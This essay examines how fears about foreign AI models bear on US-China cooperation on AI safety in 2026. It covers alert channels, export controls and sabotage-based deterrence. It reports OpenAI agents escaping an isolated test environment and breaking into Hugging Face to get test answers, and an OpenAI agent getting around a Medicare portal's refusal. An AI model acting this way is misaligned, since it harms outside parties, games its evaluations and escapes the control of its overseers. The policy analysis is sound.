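# National security fears about foreign AI models as a reason for states to cooperate on AI safety

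## What governments fear in foreign AI models and what cooperation can mean

Governments have begun to treat artificial intelligence built in other countries as a national security issue. They are mostly concerned about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known ones. Chinese developers offer models that are cheaper and almost as good, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). The size of the gap is disputed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* gives an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. It also includes claims that the gap has nearly closed and that China lacks the chips to close it.

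A government that sees danger in another country's models can approach that country's government, for instance by proposing a dialogue, a warning line or a joint rule (a counterpart initiative). It can also act alone by restricting exports, limiting who may use its own models, or testing the foreign ones itself (unilateral measures). Whether fear leads a state to talk or only to defend itself depends a good deal on what it fears and what kind of cooperation is on offer.

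Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what almost everyone else calls artificial intelligence. The White House said that President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later.

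### Two events of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that humans would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

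By May the institute had access to a newer version of the same model, which finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so models from more than one company now had this skill. These figures come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also estimates how quickly models are improving. The institute measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and tracks the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend.

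These results have limits. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Its trend line is also less certain for the longest tasks, because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more. But the jump between April and May came from a later version of a model already announced, so a government that monitored foreign models by counting new releases would have missed it.

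A real intrusion in July resolved part of what the tests had left open. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit computer systems when run as AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and it ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of its models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

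The damage was limited. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Unlike the simulated networks, Hugging Face had people and software watching for intruders, and they detected and stopped the agents after they got in.

### Four fears

The most obvious fear is that a rival government will use its models as a weapon. Axios reports that American officials and lawmakers worry China could use powerful AI in surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. Leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned that AI models will dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Much of the fear is of being surprised. Alex Stamos, a former head of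 security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they have not shown anyone, a possibility that is hard to rule out or act on. The institute's test results concern American models, so they give officials in Beijing at least as much reason to fear a rival's models as they give officials in Washington.

Criminals or terrorists could misuse a capable model built by a foreign company even if that company's government intends no harm. The AI Security Institute expects that access to the capabilities developers now keep under control may spread over time. Thieves could steal a model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. A competitor could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Or a developer could publish a comparable open-weight model, whose parameters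 are public, so anyone can run and alter it. Users who run such a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

It is less clear how much this adds to existing dangers. Axios points out that security researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without the most advanced models, often at lower cost. The greater worry is that one person with a modest budget may soon be able to carry out an attack that once took a skilled team many hours.

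The July incident illustrates a third fear, that a foreign system will escape its operators and do damage abroad. This is usually called loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority in ways they cannot promptly stop. Some experts object to how people describe such cases. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that OpenAI's staff had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the agents had followed their instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the attack almost entirely self-directed. They can both be right, because people made the choices that allowed the break-in but no person chose Hugging Face as the target. The lack of a human decision about the target would worry a foreign government more, because it means an AI system could harm its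 country even if the operators intended no harm.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so that case did not cross a national border, but one in Australia did. On 18 June, a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, refused a request from an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines, and the agent found a way around the refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the delay, because OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. One low-impact case cannot show how bad such an accident might become, but this one shows that an agent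 can enter a foreign government's system without anyone ordering it to.

Countries that use AI models they do not build fear depending on foreign developers. Most of the strongest models run on the developer's servers, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can cut a customer off, and a government with power over the developer can order it to. The customer's own government can do little about it. The US government already intervenes in access to AI technology. The Trump administration spent part of 2026 debating how Anthropic should release two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over safety and national security concerns. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global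 Times. A government could use the same kind of rule to cut off access to models.

In July, Hugging Face lost access to AI models when it needed them, though no government was involved. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Open-weight models make it easier to escape dependence on a provider, but they also make misuse harder to prevent. A government worried about both problems will find that a measure against one makes the other worse.

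### Forms of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI safety" can mean anything from a telephone line to a treaty that stops both sides from building stronger systems. The least demanding form is an alert channel, or incident channel, which one government uses to warn another of a serious event involving an AI system. Trump and Xi agreed to set one up in September 2026. Countries with such a channel promise only to warn each other, and can still build whatever AI systems they like.

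The main purpose is to prevent misattribution, which means mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack or blaming the wrong party for one. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it knew an AI agent system had broken in, but not which model the system used. OpenAI published its account five days later. If the victim had been a ministry in Beijing, officials there might have spent those days deciding how to respond to what they believed was an American attack.

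Even this modest form of cooperation requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need rules obliging its own companies to report serious incidents. Australia's wait until September shows why, since a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an event must be before one calls the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says that if either affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should be told quickly.

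Exchanging testing methods is a more demanding form of cooperation. The two governments share knowledge before anything has gone wrong, such as which dangerous abilities to look for in a new model, how to measure them, and what to do if a model has them. The AI Security Institute's simulated network is one such method. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side would have to show the other its models, but each would have to reveal some of what it knows, and a good test of attack skills can also help someone train a model in those skills.

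Joint rules on use go further again, because they restrain what a government does. Two states might promise never to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, or never to aim AI-driven attacks at hospitals. Both could still build the most capable models they can. The November statements came close to such promises but did not make them. Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and Xi, at his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, spoke of ensuring that AI always remains under human control. A rule would have to specify which decisions and systems it covers. Verification, or checking that the other party keeps the agreement, would also be a problem, because a state can break a promise about use in secret and the other side may find out only after an attack, if at all.

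Limits on development are the most demanding form of cooperation. They might include a cap on the computing power used to train a model, a pause in training, or a ban on release until a model passes agreed tests. A state that accepts such a limit gives up some of the advantage it hoped to gain, and may fall behind if its rival cheats. So it will want verification that can detect cheating before the forbidden model exists.

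A state can want one of these forms of cooperation and reject another, as the Trump administration openly has. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are consistent, because the leading country gives up very little by joining an alert channel but could lose its lead by accepting limits on development.

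Whether fear gives states a reason to cooperate therefore depends on the fear and on the form of cooperation. An official who worries mostly about escaped agents can get a good part of what she wants from an alert channel. The channel does almost nothing for a colleague who worries about deliberate attack, since an attacker will not give warning. He might want a rule on use or a limit on development, or he might trust neither and prefer export controls.

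A government can also follow both officials' advice in the same week. Three days after the Commerce Department issued its new restrictions, Trump and Xi pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account of their meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and noted that China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures.

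## The case that shared danger gives rivals reason to cooperate

Many of the people who want Washington and Beijing to work together on AI safety expect the two to remain rivals. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly President Joe Biden's national security adviser, wrote that it is too dangerous for either country to race ahead without engaging the other on the risks. People who hold this view appeal to each government's self-interest rather than asking it to trust the other. Their argument has four steps.

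### From harm across borders to selfish help

Some AI failures harm only the country where they happen. If a self-driving car malfunctions in Shenzhen, it hurts people in Shenzhen, and China can deal with it through its own regulations and courts. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, puts biased algorithms, privacy problems and deepfakes in domestic politics in the same group. A model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks is different, because the victims could be anywhere. The argument for cooperation therefore applies only to a short list of severe harms and excludes most of what regulators worry about.

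Second, a government cannot keep those harms out by regulating only its own developers. Even if Washington wrote perfect rules for American companies, a criminal in Texas could still download a Chinese open-weight model. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay (Knight and Singer, 2026), cites US government research which found that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard tricks for getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

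The DeepSeek figures are weak evidence about the models Chinese developers have released since, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. But the argument holds whatever the exact ratio, as long as attackers can choose the least restrictive model that is good enough for their purpose, which Kyle Chan calls "safety arbitrage" in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. China is also exposed to American models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on American models, and no Chinese regulation could have stopped them.

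Each country therefore gains when the other's developers are careful. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, gives the example of a technique that would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, and concludes that Americans would probably want "even our adversaries to adopt" it. The numbers are only illustrative, and officials would find both safety and capability gains hard to measure for a real technique.

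The last step of the argument is that even a hostile government has a selfish reason to help. Knight and Singer say that a narrow conversation about global AI risks is in the "selfish interests" of both countries. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a Center for American Progress report published in 2026 before the September talks, has a section headed "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust". Castro points out that American and Soviet scientists worked together on reactor safety while their governments were enemies.

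This last step does not quite follow, because a government that wants its rival to be careful does not necessarily need an agreement with it. It could publish its safety research and ask for nothing back. The Center for American Progress says the United States might want to publish research on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) and on control, even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might build the results into their open-weight models. A government could also do nothing and hope that its rival pays for its own safety work. So the argument supports helping a rival more strongly than it supports bargaining with one. Bargaining makes sense when a state wants something its rival would not do anyway, such as sharing the names of suspected attackers or slowing down.

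### What the advocates want to do first

Most proposals begin with criminals and terrorists, since neither the American nor the Chinese government wants them better armed. The Brookings essays come from American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run since 2019. Chan suggests that the two countries agree on common guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what a model will say about cyber, chemical and biological attacks. This would stop people from exploiting differences between the two countries' rules. He also wants the countries to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, such as their prompts and patterns of behaviour, and to set up emergency lines in case an attacker disguises an attack as the other country's work.

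Another Brookings contributor, Michael O'Hanlon, supports these ideas but doubts that they are enough. Arms control is easier for weapons that need large, distinctive facilities than for threats that come from computers and biological laboratories. He thinks such measures will stop attackers only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using the technology against each other. That condition is a problem for the argument that shared danger gives even enemies reason to cooperate.

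*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also starts with non-state attackers. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua center, so her essay is a good guide to what well-connected Chinese experts consider possible. She suggests that the two governments agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect, and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. Her second category is malfunctions of advanced systems, for which she suggests a joint technical working group to compare testing methods and incident reporting. Her third is systemic risk, which includes harm to children and job losses. She thinks it may be the easiest place to show goodwill because it is the least politically sensitive. However, the cross-border argument is weakest here, since each country can protect its own children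 and workers largely by itself.

Knight and Singer focus more on methods than on ranking risks. They want the two countries to discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses. The countries would also compare ways to run laboratory studies that use harmless substitutes to measure whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds. Neither side would share the specific prompts and tactics that work. They could also discuss safeguards that sit outside a model, like filters and usage restrictions, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings.

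Supporters of this argument cite gene editing as an encouraging precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and tightened its rules, which now resemble Western ones "at least on paper". But Beijing made those changes unilaterally, under foreign criticism, and got no concessions in exchange, so the episode is better evidence that China will respond to a scandal than that it will make a deal.

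The Center for American Progress puts loss of control first. It recommended that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese side ask questions. They would then ask directly whether China was open to slowing AI development to deal with genuine security threats. The report lists five results to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
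- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a regular working group on the pace of development
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
- a statement by the two presidents

The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on later that month is close to the first item.

### Chips and other disagreements

American and Chinese advocates disagree most clearly about American export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The Center for American Progress wants to keep these controls out of the talks, along with American complaints that Chinese companies distil American models, so that the two sides can concentrate on loss of control over AI. This is less even-handed than it sounds, because the export controls would stay in force during the talks.

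Xiao asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays have broader objections. Qi Haotian says that safety cooperation must be compatible with development needs and should avoid broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. Zheng Lefeng opposes "comprehensive technology denial regimes". None of the three makes talks conditional on repealing the existing controls, so the disagreement may be smaller than it appears.

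The Commerce Department's November restrictions were a small test of Xiao's advice. Trump and Xi still met three days later, but it is impossible to know whether they would have achieved more without the restrictions.

The two groups also differ about who should take part. Zheng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient, and wants to extend it through the United Nations. Qi wants cooperation to help poorer countries build their own defences. Knight and Singer would bring in other countries, such as the United Kingdom with its AI Security Institute, mainly as go-betweens.

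A third dispute is about whose companies the rules would bind. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television posted two principles for discussion with the United States. One was to distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the other was that Washington must first prove its rules work on its own companies. The Center for American Progress replies that the American government already restricts its own developers more than Chinese ones. For example, it kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and has exempted Chinese open-weight models from its secret licensing arrangements.

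### Buying time

Some advocates go further and want the two countries to slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this work. They wanted governments to be able to slow it down later if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

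The statement's signatories want to involve other countries because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which helped shape the statement's language, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

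Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed, and in September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks they can learn much more from today's models, and so could make good use of extra time. He believes that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is an experienced developer's judgement, but he does not estimate how much each year would reduce the risk.

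His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company and check that it keeps its commitments. Anthropic has promised to accept such evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to common standards and to limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei also wants China to stay behind. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, though he accepted that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Such controls could help safety, because a country with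 a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls would help the company whether or not they made anyone safer.

Beijing answered within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). In his reported remarks, Guo did not mention a slower pace, and he called on all parties to work together on AI. He was objecting to the hostility, understandably, because under this plan Chinese companies would agree to slow down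 while the United States made sure they could not catch up. His answer comes close to rejecting the slowdown Amodei proposed, but it leaves open how Beijing would respond to one without the chip controls.

American leaders were no more receptive. Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

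Both reactions show why shared danger gives countries a stronger reason to share safety methods than to slow down. A country can gain from giving away a safety technique even if it gets nothing back. If it slows down alone, developers elsewhere may still build the dangerous system just as soon.

### Danger on both sides

*US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop of the China newsletter Sinocism drafted with an AI model, limits the agenda to risks where the two countries are "mutually vulnerable" and cannot fully protect themselves alone. All these proposals depend on that condition. It rules out discussing AI that one government uses as a weapon against the other, since the attacker wants the harm. The agenda can include criminals with a dangerous model and AI agents that escape their operators, but only if both governments believe they could be victims.

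American advocates tend to assume that Beijing believes this. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably expects such a system to come from a hurried American company. Cooperation would then be "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation". This is a plausible American guess about Chinese thinking, but Chinese officials may mean something different by losing control of AI.

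Even if both countries are in danger, the danger may not be equal. An agreement may still be worthwhile when the risk is somewhat uneven, but a government that expects its rival to suffer most of the damage has much less reason to help prevent it, and may demand something in return, such as chips.

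## The case for staying ahead and denying access

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the Trump administration's relationship with China on AI, is also one of the bluntest advocates of beating China. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Anyone who believes this will be reluctant to trade advanced chips for promises about safety, because they see the American lead as the country's main protection.

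### The winner-takes-all argument

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) carefully sets out this view before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. The argument is that a country with AGI could run huge numbers of these systems as scientists, engineers and planners. Its economy would grow and its technology would advance much faster than any other country's, and this would lead to military superiority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

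A rival a few months behind can ordinarily catch up. With AI, the worry is that capable systems may take over AI research itself, so that each generation builds the next one faster and the gap widens. Even a lead of six to nine months, David Sacks's estimate of the American lead, could then become permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers may eventually catch up.

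President Trump made this argument at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). He claimed that the United States led China "by a lot" and promised to encourage the technology rather than restrict it, with the Department of Justice keeping watch.

The second step in the argument is that a rival's model is dangerous because the rival has it. Bessent told a congressional committee in September that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. This is a serious objection to Washington helping to make Chinese models safer. A model that reliably does what its operators want is less likely to escape, but is also a better weapon if they are hostile.

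Third, a pause gives the rival time to catch up, and competitors can copy any model that a company sells access to. On the day of Bessent's September warning, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of data that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government may have been aware of this. Bessent calls "distillation", the term for this kind of copying, "a polite scientific word for steal". Sceptics of agreements also point out that American officials accused China of breaking a 2015 promise not to hack companies for commercial secrets.

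Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign points to the outcomes of the resulting prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. The points only rank the outcomes, since nobody can measure the real payoffs.

On this view, fear of foreign models is a reason to build faster, guard the technology and harden defences at home, but a state can do all this and still talk to its rivals. In May, Bessent said that Washington could hold "wholesome discussions" with Beijing because the US was ahead, and he doubted the same discussions would be happening if China had the lead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). But a Chinese official who accepted this reasoning would put off serious talks until China had caught up.

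On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead would most likely help by letting the side with the better model find and fix the flaws in its own software first. A hospital, for example, benefits only if it installs the fixes. The Treasury has been working on this part with large banks since March and has extended the work to smaller ones. It feeds what it learns into Project Gold Eagle, which Bessent describes as a clearinghouse for lessons about resilience. Such defences need no agreement with Beijing, and they also work against criminals.

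### The chip rules of November 2026

Export controls target specialised chips, the part of AI that is easiest to stop at a border. Ideas and model parameters travel over the internet, but a developer also needs large numbers of these chips to train and run a frontier model, and American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones. If Chinese developers cannot get enough chips, they will have to train weaker models or run fewer copies.

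Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but for several years they could apparently get around the controls by renting time on those chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In October 2023 the United States banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not expressly mention computing power sold as a service.

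The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies based in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Officials will review applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban.

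"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. That is the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, a small cluster for frontier training, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold covers the combined capacity of data centres that share computing resources, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting work between them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to restricted customers.

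Exporters must check who owns a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The bureau says it is concerned about models that could help a hostile government develop weapons of mass destruction, or spy on or disrupt computer networks. It exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use because it does not think they pose the same threat.

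Other parts of the rule deal with smuggling and manufacturing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau also tightened the checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

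The restriction on remote access may not survive a legal challenge. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing power, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A bill on remote access has passed the House of Representatives.

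The administration has not been consistent about denying access either. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain advanced chips bound for China would be refused with a review of each application. Sales of any such chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to customers for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). The H200, Nvidia's second-best chip, was still on sale to China under licence in November, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the winner-takes-all argument.

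Concern for diplomatic relations can also delay security measures. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

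### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country unsure of winning might instead try to ensure that nobody wins. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a much narrower definition than Trump's.

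"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one state starts a crash programme to build superintelligence. If it succeeds, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Its rival expects to lose either way, so it has good reason to disable the project first, perhaps with a cyberattack or even a strike on a data centre. The first state can foresee this, so it holds back.

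The analogy with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack has happened, but under MAIM it would have to act before the dangerous system exists, based on a guess about what is happening inside a rival's data centre. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, examines the conditions that deterrence would have to meet. Other states must be able to detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it, and the interruption must prevent superintelligence. Destroying one data centre may only delay a project if its staff and methods survive.

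*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. It also warns that uncertainty about sabotage makes miscalculation more likely. A fire at a Chinese data centre could be an accident or an American attack, and an AI agent that escaped from its operators and broke into a rival's laboratory would look a lot like the sabotage both sides had been expecting. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical of MAIM.

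AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argues from states' existing incentives. Superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, so a rival could treat an attempt to build such AI as an act of war. This gives good reason to expect governments to consider sabotage, but less reason to expect the threat of it to keep the peace, since a state that fears sabotage might hide or disperse its project instead of stopping it.

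MAIM also conflicts with the policy of building as fast as possible. If Chinese leaders believe Trump's slogan, they have a reason to attack American AI projects before one succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main dangers of a race for this reason. Deterrence even creates a need for talks, because each government has to know which projects the other would not tolerate.

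### China's version

Chinese officials also have reason to distrust dependence on a rival. Chinese companies have relied on American chips that Washington can cut off, so making chips in China is a security measure as well as an industrial policy.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, put this view bluntly at a conference in Malaysia. According to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, he said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and is pushing for AI leadership for that reason. Gao, who does not speak for the government, also described China's "grip" on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons manufacturers need, as a way to stop the United States from using AI for evil.

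Beijing has already used this kind of pressure. In October 2025 it announced new export controls on rare earths. It then agreed to suspend them, and in return the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. In June, Bessent had warned that the United States would retaliate against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). Washington therefore had reason to take the threat seriously when China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November.

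### The costs of denial and the limits of a lead

Critics say export controls speed up the industry they are supposed to hold back. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has to buy Chinese ones, which gives domestic manufacturers money and experience they would otherwise lack. American officials anticipated this, and the controls of December 2024 aimed to impair China's semiconductor industry as well as delay its advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

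The best recent evidence is ambiguous. Bessent said on 20 November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Critics can say that Chinese companies learned from years of denial not to rely on American suppliers, while supporters can say that China would have wanted its own chips anyway and that a gap of many years shows the controls are working. Bessent is not a neutral judge of the gap, and nobody knows how good Chinese chips would be today without the controls.

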